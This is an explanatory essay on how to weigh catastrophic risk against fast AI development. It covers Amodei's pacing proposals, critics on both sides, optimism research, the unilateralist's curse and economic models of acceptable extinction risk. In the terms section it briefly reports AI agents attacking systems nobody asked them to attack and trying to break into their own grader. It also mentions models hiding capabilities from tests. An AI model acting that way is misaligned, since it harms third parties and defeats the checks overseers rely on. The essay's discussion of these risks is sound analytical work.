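# Weighing catastrophic risk while developing technology fast

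## What is the disagreement about fast progress and catastrophic risk?

Some technologies could save a great many lives but could also kill a great many people through accident or misuse, and the people who build, study and regulate them disagree about how fast to develop them. AI that can do biology is a clear example. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, describes both sides in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also lists bioterrorism among its possible uses. If he is right about both, patients will die in each year of delay whom that year's cures would have saved, but moving faster leaves less time to learn how the technology could go wrong.

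Research can create catastrophic risks even when no one intends harm. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) describes how researchers accidentally made mousepox, a virus that infects mice, far more lethal. Later work produced a version that killed even vaccinated mice, and some scientists fear that a similar change to smallpox would let it kill vaccinated people.

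Suppose a technology will save a million lives a year once it arrives, and an extra year of safety work would cut the chance that it kills a billion people from 1% to 0.9%. Waiting a year would lose a million lives, and the lower risk would save a million on average. Someone who thinks the extra year would reduce the risk twice as much should wait, and someone who thinks it would reduce the risk half as much should go ahead. Nobody has measured how much an extra year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI, which is a large part of why informed people disagree so much.

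### The terms

A *catastrophic risk* is a chance of harm to a large share of humanity or to civilisation's basic functions. An *existential risk* is a chance of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a third of all people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Max_Daniel (2021) points out in *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* that permanent stagnation would also count as an existential loss, so standing still is not safe by definition.

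*Frontier AI* means the most capable general AI models at a given time. An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to break into the software that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears what an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could do. Misalignment is only part of the danger. As Nielsen argues, a perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm on behalf of a doomsday cult, so the most important factor is how much power the system gives whoever, or whatever, directs it.

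*Recursive self-improvement* happens when AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote then that it had not reached this point and that the outcome was not inevitable. A partial version already exists, in which people direct the research and AI does a growing share of it.

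### Von Neumann in 1955

The worry is older than AI. In June 1955 *Fortune* published *Can We Survive Technology?* by the mathematician John von Neumann, whose computing machine had played a key part in building the hydrogen bomb and who by then sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. Von Neumann (1955) attributed the danger to a lack of room to expand. Since the mid-eighteenth century, he argued, faster machines had done little to shorten the time that large undertakings took, because human reactions and habits set the pace. The machines had instead enlarged the area over which people could act. Expanding into new territory had absorbed the strain, but by the middle of the twentieth century the area affected was the whole earth, which left no new territory.

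Von Neumann attributed the danger to technological power itself rather than to any one invention, writing that "its danger is intrinsic." He argued that the techniques that create the danger are also useful, and that the more useful they are, the more they can destabilise.

He thought a ban on the worst technologies would fail. Fields of science depend on one another so closely that, in the long run, suppressing one would require ending all technological progress. Governments had tried to keep secret military research separate from open research, and the separation lasted perhaps five years. A ban would have to last much longer and cover the whole world, while every country had a military reason to cheat. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled the quarrels that made it necessary. He also doubted that an industrial civilisation would accept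 such a restraint before the disasters had happened. He would have preferred to abolish war, but he did not expect that either. People would have to rely on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which could make them only relatively safe.

Some of his forecasts were poor. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and that people would be intervening in the climate on a vast scale. He also warned that most first guesses about such changes are wrong, which partly excuses him. His most hopeful remark was that humanity has passed similar tests before and seems to have an inborn ability to come through. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because only a species that had survived could make it.

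The case against bans is stronger, but it is directed at permanent bans. Von Neumann acknowledged that even a few years gained through military secrecy may be important. Most of his objections therefore don't rule out slowing down for a year or two while researchers finish a particular piece of safety work.

### AI at the end of 2026

His question about whether people can adjust fast enough has become a practical one. In November METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study based on extensive access to Anthropic. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes its finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that greater use of AI in the research itself could explain about 80% of the acceleration.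 Anthropic told investors that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026). Amodei said on 30 November that models cannot yet build their successors without people but could become able to in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

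### Go as fast as possible

President Trump, the most powerful person arguing for speed, has cited the risk that China catches up as a reason for lighter rules and has warned that strict ones could slow American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Some founders of AI companies add that the power to restrain AI is itself dangerous. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out everyone else, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

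A more developed argument comes from progress studies, a movement of writers and researchers who want to understand and sustain scientific and economic progress. One of them, Jason Crawford, wrote in the discussion under Max_Daniel's post that even if huge risks lie ahead, he was not convinced that slowing down reduces them. He suggested that the best protection may be more knowledge, technology, infrastructure and wealth, which come from speeding up. He also agrees that material progress has run ahead of moral and social progress, and he calls this dangerous. His argument depends on the empirical claim that growth produces protection faster than it produces new ways to do harm, and he offered it as a possibility rather than a finding.

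Another argument for speed gets stronger the less time one expects civilisation to have left, provided one also thinks little can be done to extend that time. The economist Tyler Cowen has guessed, half in jest, that advanced civilisation has six or seven hundred years left. Max_Daniel worked through what a short future would imply. Over 500 years, growth of 3% a year instead of 2% gives about 21 doublings of output instead of 14, which makes the world roughly a hundred times richer at the end. Over millions of years, however, physical limits end exponential growth early on, so a faster start matters far less than a tiny change in the chance of survival.

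### Stop, or nearly stop

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He first read Amodei's call to slow down as an offer to drive at 50. After Amodei gave figures, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised his reading of the offer to 85 and repeated his own advice, which is to stop the car. He was reacting to a promise that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total twelve weeks.

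Others agree with him. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed a protest at Anthropic and an effort to sue AI companies to make them stop, both in November 2026.

Stopping appeals to some because it doesn't require anyone to know how far development can safely go. Nielsen lends it some support. He thinks science may one day discover "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. If no defence could work against such a recipe, he concedes, the only protection would be to suppress the branches of science that lead to it. Von Neumann, however, gave reasons for thinking that suppression will not last. Advocates of stopping therefore need to explain who would enforce it, while those who want to keep building need to say what they would do about a recipe with no defence.

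### Proceed while weighing the dangers

Amodei, the best-known holder of the middle position, advocates *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. At its best, this is a careful optimism that examines how things could go wrong and expects a good outcome if stated conditions are met. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their models, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He therefore asks how to build AI as well as whether to. He considers a stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might develop the technology first and because its benefits are large.

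Amodei would presumably reply that the risks become clearer as the technology advances. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because studying the alignment of those models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are capable enough to help researchers learn what goes wrong, and he believes that an extra year or two of such study could greatly reduce the risk. Perhaps the main disagreement between him and Häggström is whether careful work on existing systems can show at what point AI development becomes catastrophic. If it can, a slower approach is safer, but if people can find that point only by passing it, slowing down just delays the catastrophe.

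Others in the industry have moved somewhat towards pacing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed humans. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views in Hyperdimensional, wants law to keep people in real control of AI development. He also fears that alarm about self-improving AI will lead governments to block progress in fields like biomedicine, which puts him closer to the advocates of speed. Many longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, favour *differential technology development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The order in which technologies arrive can matter a lot. In Nielsen's example, long-range nuclear missiles are less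 of a threat if a working missile shield arrives before many countries have them.

The obvious weak point in Amodei's middle position is that it depends on skilled and fairly cautious developers being able to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards handle most of the problems of present systems, but whether they would handle those of much more capable systems is disputed.

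### What weighing the dangers involves

Von Neumann asked for day-to-day judgement without explaining what it consists of. For a developer, it has to include at least finding the dangers, estimating them, setting a limit in advance, and being able to stop. Being good at one of these does not make up for failing at another.

Finding the dangers is hard even for experts. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen adds a difficulty specific to AI more intelligent than people, which is that people cannot describe in detail any route to disaster that takes superhuman intelligence to find. Developers therefore test their models, and some let outsiders examine them. In October, Anthropic agreed to have METR assess its models and safety practices.

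Estimates of the risk differ widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment testing for Claude, puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade above 10%, while the Brazilian researcher Fabro Steibel regards superintelligence as still fiction; both views appear in Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026). People also dispute measurements of the present. Hyperdimensional reports that sceptics of the METR study complained that Anthropic had redacted too much of the data, or that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models were improving. If Amodei is right that the risk depends on how developers act, a percentage is incomplete without the forecaster's assumptions about what they will do.

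A limit should be fixed in advance because the people who decide later will have spent heavily on the model and will have a rival close behind. Amodei wants a law that could block training or use when a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching progress in safeguards, according to InfoCom. He also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model is used to improve later ones, compared with the 14 days his own company has adopted. A limit also has to be definite enough for an outsider to see when a company has crossed it. The "flexible" limits that Altman and Brockman propose will need much more detail to meet that standard.

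Stopping AI development takes power as well as willingness. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but so far companies have only delayed. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also had to answer to public shareholders since 19 November. A government could stop every company within its borders at once, but Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, estimates that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

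## What separates considered optimism from unconsidered optimism?

Considered and unconsidered optimists may make the same forecast about AI, but they differ in how they reached it and in what would change their minds. A considered optimist has studied how AI could fail and thinks people can prevent the failures, while an unconsidered one expects AI to turn out well because new technology usually has. Several writers disagree about how much optimists have to know or do for their optimism to count as considered.

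### Waiting for presents and planning a treehouse

In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer distinguishes complacent optimism, the feeling of a child waiting for presents, from conditional optimism, the feeling of a child thinking about building a treehouse. The second child expects something really cool if she can find wood and nails and persuade some other kids to help.

Romer, who won a Nobel prize for work on the causes of technological change, first drew the distinction in 2016 while discussing research on natural resource prices. Over two centuries, annual extraction grew a hundredfold or even a thousandfold, yet prices showed no long-run upward trend because people kept inventing cheaper ways to extract resources. Progress came so easily that it seemed to require no effort. Romer argues that it comes from things people do, and that small incentives are enough to produce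 a lot of it.

Incentives can also reward the wrong inventions. As long as nobody pays for the damage from burning fossil fuels, cheaper extraction makes climate change worse. Romer's optimism therefore depends on policy, such as a tax on greenhouse gases that starts very low and rises steadily, so that inventors start looking at once for ways to avoid paying it. If governments adopt policies like this, he expects the world to be able to end extreme poverty while doing less harm to nature.

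Anyone can check whether governments have met that condition, but an optimist who states a condition clearly can still be too hopeful that someone will meet it. Romer was willing to bet that other countries would cooperate fairly easily once the United States took the lead, though he offered no evidence for this comparable to two centuries of price data.

In *The Bright Side*, an extract from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch treats optimism mainly as a way of explaining failure. In his view, when people try to improve something and fail, it is always because they did not know enough in time. If the laws of physics allow a cure for a disease, only a lack of knowledge, time or resources can keep people from finding it. Deutsch tells the story of a condemned prisoner who wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's favourite horse to talk. In a year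 the king might die, or the prisoner might escape or learn a convincing conjuring trick. The prisoner can't know today which new idea will save him, so he shouldn't plan as if there will never be one.

Deutsch rejects both blind optimism and blind pessimism. Bizcommunity quotes him defining blind optimism as proceeding as if we knew that bad outcomes won't happen. Blind pessimism, which he identifies with the precautionary principle, is the policy of avoiding everything that people don't know to be safe. He argues that this principle also rules out standing still, because nobody knows that today's knowledge and wealth are enough to handle the next unforeseen disaster.

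This is a good argument against banning everything unproven, but it helps much less with a decision about a particular dangerous technology. A problem can be solvable in principle and still kill everyone before anyone solves it. The prisoner also had nothing to lose by promising to teach the horse to talk, since the king was going to execute him anyway, whereas a free man would be foolish to stake his life on it. Someone dying of an incurable disease is in roughly the prisoner's position with regard to AI, but most people are not.

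Nielsen starts from the danger instead. He thinks wise optimists tend to make good futures and foolish optimists bad ones. He compares foolish optimists to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong, and calls them the descendants of the people who promoted asbestos and leaded petrol. A wise optimist accepts that the danger is real and works to overcome it by developing safety and capabilities together, which Nielsen calls "coceleration". He asks for more than Romer does, because his optimist must already be acting, whereas Romer's child may still be only thinking about the treehouse.

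The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, asks which versions of the view can survive criticism. He defines techno-optimism as the position that good does or will prevail over bad and that technology plays a key role in bringing this about. Small improvements don't count. If life were mostly miserable and everyone then got an extra ice cream every week, life would be better, but there would still be no grounds for optimism. A techno-optimist needs to defend four premises:

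- what the facts are, or will be;
- which values to judge them by;
- that good outweighs bad when judged by those values;
- that technology is an important reason why.

In its strongest form, the view is that technology is certain to make good prevail by a long way, without any help. Danaher thinks nobody can defend this, mostly because nobody can forecast technology well enough. He cites Michael Keary, who criticised climate models for assuming smooth technological growth when past growth came in bursts and sometimes by luck. Danaher notes that confident pessimists have the same problem.

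He defends the much more modest view that a good outcome is possible and that whether it happens depends partly on what people do together. Believing this makes people more likely to act, so he argues that they should cultivate the belief and act on it. That includes building institutions to choose between ideas, because neither markets, which select what is profitable, nor democracies, which select what is popular, reliably select what is good for people in the long run.

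Danaher's modest version of optimism is easy to accept, but it gives little support for building fast. Even someone who thinks a catastrophe is 90% likely can agree that a good outcome is possible and worth working for. To justify building, an optimist needs some idea of how likely the good outcome is, and Danaher says nobody can know this with much confidence.

Deutsch and Romer also disagree about what should worry an optimist. Deutsch told the science writer John Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that geoengineering is essential and that cutting carbon dioxide emissions should rank only third among responses to climate change. Romer wants to steer invention away from fossil fuels. Deutsch trusts people to repair the damage as their knowledge grows, but Romer thinks growing knowledge can itself do damage when the incentives are wrong. Romer's worry seems more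 important for a technology whose worst failures would be permanent.

### Andreessen's case for confidence

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-founded the investment firm a16z, is much more confident than any of them. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that everything good depends on growth, and that growth has to come from technology because population and natural resources can't supply it forever. His examples of problems solved by technology are starvation, eased by the Green Revolution, darkness, by electric light, and pandemics, by vaccines. He concludes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology creates. He says AI could prevent deaths from car crashes and disease, and calls deaths caused by holding it back "a form of murder". He denies being a utopian, and says he believes in testing ideas empirically and taking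 people as they are.

The strongest reason for his confidence is his view that markets force sellers who fail their customers to learn or go out of business, so bad products tend to disappear. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates, with the rest going to society. If that is right, delaying a useful technology to restrain a company mostly hurts the people who would have used it. Companies may even innovate too little, since they ignore nearly all of the benefit to others.

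But a company can also ignore harm to others. A firm whose product started a pandemic could lose everything it owned and still pay for only a tiny part of the damage. The Nordhaus figure describes how creators and society share the gains, but it doesn't measure how large the losses could be. In Romer's example of fossil fuels, a working market rewarded harmful inventions.

Markets correct some dangers much better than others. Nielsen describes how the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, crashed several times soon after its launch. Its sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft. The danger was immediate and obvious to customers, and the industry survived to learn from it. The harm from CFCs was neither immediate nor obvious. Manufacturers adopted them because the ammonia in early refrigerators sometimes leaked and killed people, and decades passed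 before scientists understood that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Governments then needed a treaty to phase them out. So anyone who expects the market to make AI safe should explain why AI's worst failures would resemble the Comet's crashes.

### Why a good track record is weak evidence

Andreessen's list of solved problems is part of a larger body of evidence. The New Optimists, the most famous of whom is the psychologist Steven Pinker, point to two centuries of improvement, in which child mortality fell from 43% to 4% and literacy rose from 12% to 85%. Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe* accepts these figures but rejects the conclusion that humanity is heading in the right direction. The figures describe only what happened, and judging how safe people were also requires considering what could easily have happened. A seventeenth-century war could be terrible,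 but nobody had weapons that could threaten the whole species. Nuclear weapons added a "grim left tail" of catastrophic possibilities, even as ordinary life improved.

Palladium's main example comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. The US Navy was dropping depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and its captain, who thought war had begun, wanted to use a nuclear weapon. According to Palladium, he needed the consent of two other officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Accounts conflict, and although Palladium names Florida as the target, the weapon was a torpedo that endangered the American ships nearby instead. Still, because war was avoided, the literacy figures for 1963 would be the same whether the chance of nuclear war the year before had been one in a thousand or one in three.

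A long period without catastrophe proves little about how small the risk is. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one is about 45% (0.99^80). If the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance is about 92%. Eighty years without nuclear war are therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, even though it is ten times smaller. Over the next century, however, a 1% annual risk adds up to a 63% chance of war, compared with about 10% for a 0.1% annual risk.

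The record is even weaker evidence about extinction. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* objects that only survivors can look back on a clean record, an objection that also weakens von Neumann's hope. Pinker replies to this kind of worry that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a stated probability of disaster mostly reflects how confident the forecaster feels. He is right about that, but it doesn't make the risk low, and it applies to optimists' estimates too.

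A long track record is good evidence about common, recoverable harms, and someone boarding an airliner can reasonably rely on it. But it is poor evidence about rare disasters, and a new kind of technology has hardly any track record.

### What psychologists have found

People also tend to judge their own prospects too favourably. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average they rated themselves about 15% more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and about 20% less likely to experience the bad ones. In a second study, students listed the factors that affected their own chances, and Weinstein showed the lists to another group. That group became less optimistic, though not completely realistic, apparently because the lists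 reminded them that other people had good reasons for hope too.

Some of this effect may be a statistical illusion. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that most people have a below-average risk of a rare misfortune, because a few people at high risk pull the average up. People who judge their own risk correctly can therefore appear unrealistically optimistic in a survey.

The evidence on planning avoids this problem, because researchers can compare each forecast with what happened. The *planning fallacy* is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when one knows that similar projects ran late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross studied it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 students when they would finish their theses. The average prediction was 34 days, but the average thesis took nearly 56, and only about 30% of the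 students finished by the date they had predicted. Even when asked how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, the students gave an average answer of 49 days.

Two of their other findings suggest a remedy. The bias disappeared when students had to connect their predictions to how long similar tasks had taken them before, and it did not appear when people predicted how long someone else would take. These experiments involved student work rather than frontier AI models, and they measured forecasts of time rather than danger. But an AI company that promises to finish its safety work before a launch is making this kind of forecast, and it could publish how long its earlier safety work took compared with the plan. Outsiders should probably make the forecast as well.

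Optimism may also do some good. Danaher cites studies by Shelley Taylor and her colleagues in which patients with HIV or breast cancer tended to do better if they believed they could influence their health. This may be because they felt less stress and took better care of themselves, though some may have been hopeful because they were less ill to begin with. Even if the hope itself helped, it worked through what the patients did. Confidence could likewise help a team persist with a hard safety problem, but it can't make a finished model safer, so it shouldn't affect the decision to release one.

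### When the most optimistic actor decides

Even if every developer overcame these biases and cared only about the common good, they could still go wrong as a group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider cases in which several agents can each take a step that affects everyone (*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016). If each agent acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

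Imagine that five laboratories could each release a technology that does more harm than good, with a true value to the world of −1. None of them knows this. Each makes its own estimate of the value, which is right on average but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. A laboratory releases the technology if its estimate is above zero.

A laboratory's estimate is above zero only if its error exceeds +1, which is half a standard deviation. This happens 31% of the time, so each laboratory correctly holds back 69% of the time. The chance that all five hold back is 0.69^5, or about 16%, so at least one releases the technology about 84% of the time. With ten laboratories, that rises to about 97%. No laboratory in the example is greedy or careless. The most optimistic of the five estimates the value at about +1.3 on average and sincerely believes that it is helping.

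Sharing estimates reduces the risk much more than better research does. If the laboratories halve their errors, each goes wrong only 16% of the time, but at least one of the five still does so 58% of the time. If they average their five estimates and proceed only when the average is above zero, they go wrong about 13% of the time. Laboratories that can't consult each other could instead require a higher estimated value before proceeding. Each would have to require about +1.9 or more to bring the group's risk back down to the 31% of a single laboratory.

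Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the unilateralist's curse with the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder therefore bids below her own estimate. Similarly, a laboratory that wants to go ahead when equally competent rivals have declined should suspect it has made a mistake. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage such actors from acting alone.

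*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act alone have often done good, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The arithmetic helps explain why. If the technology's true value is +1 instead of −1, each laboratory wrongly holds back 31% of the time, but all five do so only 0.3% of the time. If they had to act on their average estimate, they would miss the good technology 13% of the time. Letting the boldest laboratory go ahead makes sense when mistakes do little harm and successes are valuable, as with most inventions, but much less sense when one mistake could kill a billion people.

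AI companies do not fit the model exactly. They hire from one another and read the same research, so their errors overlap. This weakens the curse, because five companies with similar opinions have fewer than five separate chances to make a mistake, but averaging their opinions also corrects less. They also stand to make a lot of money, which could raise all their estimates together. People who thought AI was too dangerous to build mostly did not start AI companies, so even the average opinion among developers is probably too hopeful.

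### Pessimists make mistakes too

Nielsen thinks there is often "a type of hubris in pessimism". People who don't know a solution, and have no friends who know one, can easily come to believe that none exists. He grew up expecting nuclear war, acid rain or the ozone hole to kill hundreds of millions of people. He also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who came home from building the atomic bomb and thought people putting up bridges were crazy, because it would all soon be destroyed. Almost forty years later, Feynman was glad they had ignored him.

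This is a fair warning, but the calculation about nuclear war applies here too. The bridges' survival doesn't tell us whether Feynman was foolish to worry. The ozone hole is a better example, and it supports Romer's kind of optimism more than Andreessen's. Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, began looking for substitutes more than a decade before it backed the switch, and governments agreed on a treaty because scientists had alarmed them. Anyone who had called the problem insoluble or expected it to solve itself would have been wrong.

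Gloom can also discourage people from acting. Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked so grim that they had to focus on themselves and the people they loved. Romer likewise thinks that pessimism tends to produce denial and apathy. *A Detailed Critique* replies that fear can also motivate people, and that fear led its author to work on these risks. The survey doesn't establish that gloom makes people withdraw, since selfish people may find gloomy forecasts more convincing.

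Häggström once described both optimism and pessimism as distortions of the evidence. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink*, Häggström (2024) asked whether erring in either direction is equally bad. Too much optimism could lead people to build something unsafe, while too much pessimism could make them unnecessarily cautious, which is less obviously catastrophic, or make them give up.

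He answers by separating two kinds of pessimism. One is about whether researchers can solve the technical problem of aligning AI, and here he wants experts to say what they think, however bleak. He once wondered whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field who thinks humanity will probably fail, should have been more restrained. He changed his mind because false reassurance might lead a developer to release a system that only looked safe in the laboratory.

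The other question is whether companies and countries can agree not to build a dangerous system. A company that expects its rivals to race has less reason to hold back, and if it races too, it gives them a reason to race. Pessimism about cooperation can therefore be self-fulfilling. Häggström considers it especially dangerous when combined with optimism about the technical problem. He finds both in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 report in which the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to race towards human-level AI.

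Häggström is persuasive about cooperation, but a developer can't assume that its rivals will be reasonable. It can find out by offering to slow down if they do. On the technical question, moving too fast seems a far worse mistake than waiting too long if it causes extinction, because that is permanent. A developer that waits too long can start again, although people may die in the meantime who could have lived.

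### A test an outsider could apply

Outsiders can't see how carefully a developer has thought, and asking the developer will not help much, since the most optimistic laboratory in the example above was sincere. They can look for three things to judge this.

The first difference is that considered optimism comes with a stated condition. Romer's optimism depends on whether governments adopt a particular policy. A developer should likewise say what has to be true for its plan to go well, for instance that its safety tests can detect a model that is hiding what it can do. Outsiders can then judge how likely that is, including the parts that depend on other people.

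A developer should also name, in advance, the evidence that would change its plan. Otherwise it can treat every year without a disaster as proof that it was right, even though a clean record proves very little. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that statement alone doesn't specify what would convince the company. A more useful promise would be that if outside testers catch a model deceiving them more than a certain number of times, and the developer can't fix the problem within three months, it will not train a larger one.

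Andreessen's claim that more technology can solve any material problem fails this part of the test, because a defender could treat any disaster that left survivors as another problem for technology to solve. Blind pessimism also fails, because someone who opposes everything that might be unsafe is asking for a proof of safety that nobody can give. A critic who wants AI development to stop should be able to say what result would persuade her to let it continue.

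Finally, outsiders should ask what the developer has already given up. A developer can make promises without giving anything up, so Nielsen looks for sacrifices in the present. The sacrifice has to be one that a company indifferent to safety would refuse to make. Delaying a profitable product to finish a safety test might count, but fixing a fault that annoys customers doesn't, because any company would do that.

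A developer could pass all three parts and still be wrong. It might choose a condition that is too easy to meet, or make a real sacrifice for a precaution that doesn't work. It could also examine the danger carefully, estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe, and decide that the benefits were worth it. That would count as considered optimism, but the people who had to share the risk might not accept the decision.

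## How much risk of catastrophe would faster progress be worth?

A developer who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe and builds anyway must think the benefits are worth a risk that large. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate the highest chance of human extinction that people should accept in return for the gains from a new technology. Their answers range from under 1% to nearly 100%, because they make different assumptions about what people would gain and whose lives count.

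### A single bet

Suppose a technology will multiply everyone's consumption by k, but has a probability d of killing everyone. Consumption, c, is the value of the goods and services a person uses in a year. Economists represent how good a year of life is by its *utility*, u(c), and usually set the utility of being dead at zero. Taking the bet then gives an expected utility of (1 − d) × u(kc), while refusing it gives u(c). The largest risk worth taking is the one that makes these equal:

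d = 1 − u(c)/u(kc)

People should accept up to a 50% risk of catastrophe if the technology would make a year of life twice as good, but only up to about 9% if it would make life a tenth better.

Using the formula requires an estimate of how good life already is compared with death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) assumes that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. He starts from a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which comes to $250,000 a year, or roughly six times average consumption. But people who accept small risks at that price might not accept a gamble with everyone's lives on the same terms.

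One also has to say how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility. Set today's consumption at 1. With logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of 1, u(c) = 6 + ln c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. With a curvature of 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so each doubling adds half as much as the one before and no fortune can raise utility above 7. The largest acceptable risks are then:

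| Increase in consumption | Logarithmic utility | Curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 8% |
| 10-fold | 28% | 13% |
| 100-fold | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000-fold | 54% | 14% |
| Without limit | approaches 100% | about 14% |

With a curvature of 2, the average American already has six of the seven units of utility that money could bring. Risking six units to gain one makes sense only if the chance of losing is below one in seven, or about 14%. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune justifies any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that unappealing, and it does seem wrong, since few people with comfortable lives would toss a coin between death and unlimited wealth.

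The answer also depends on how rich people already are. With a curvature of 2, someone living on half the average American's consumption should accept a risk of up to 29% for unlimited wealth, while someone living on twice the average should accept only 7%. Because everyone would face the same risk, no single limit would suit them all.

### Faster growth and longer lives

In Jones's simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, so that risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and using AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to consumption, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have run a 33% risk of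 extinction. With a utility curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, it would be better not to start using AI at all, even with logarithmic utility, because the risk would be equivalent to losing 12% of consumption and the gain would be only 10%. A difference of one percentage point, which nobody knows how to measure, can therefore change the best choice from 40 years of AI to none.

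In a richer model, people face the risk once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year. The largest risks worth accepting are:

| What AI brings | Curvature close to 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
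| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2, people in Jones's model would accept a risk of at most about 7% in exchange for infinite consumption, half the 14% limit in the single bet. The limit is lower because people who turn down AI in this model still get richer, at 2% a year, so they give up less by refusing.

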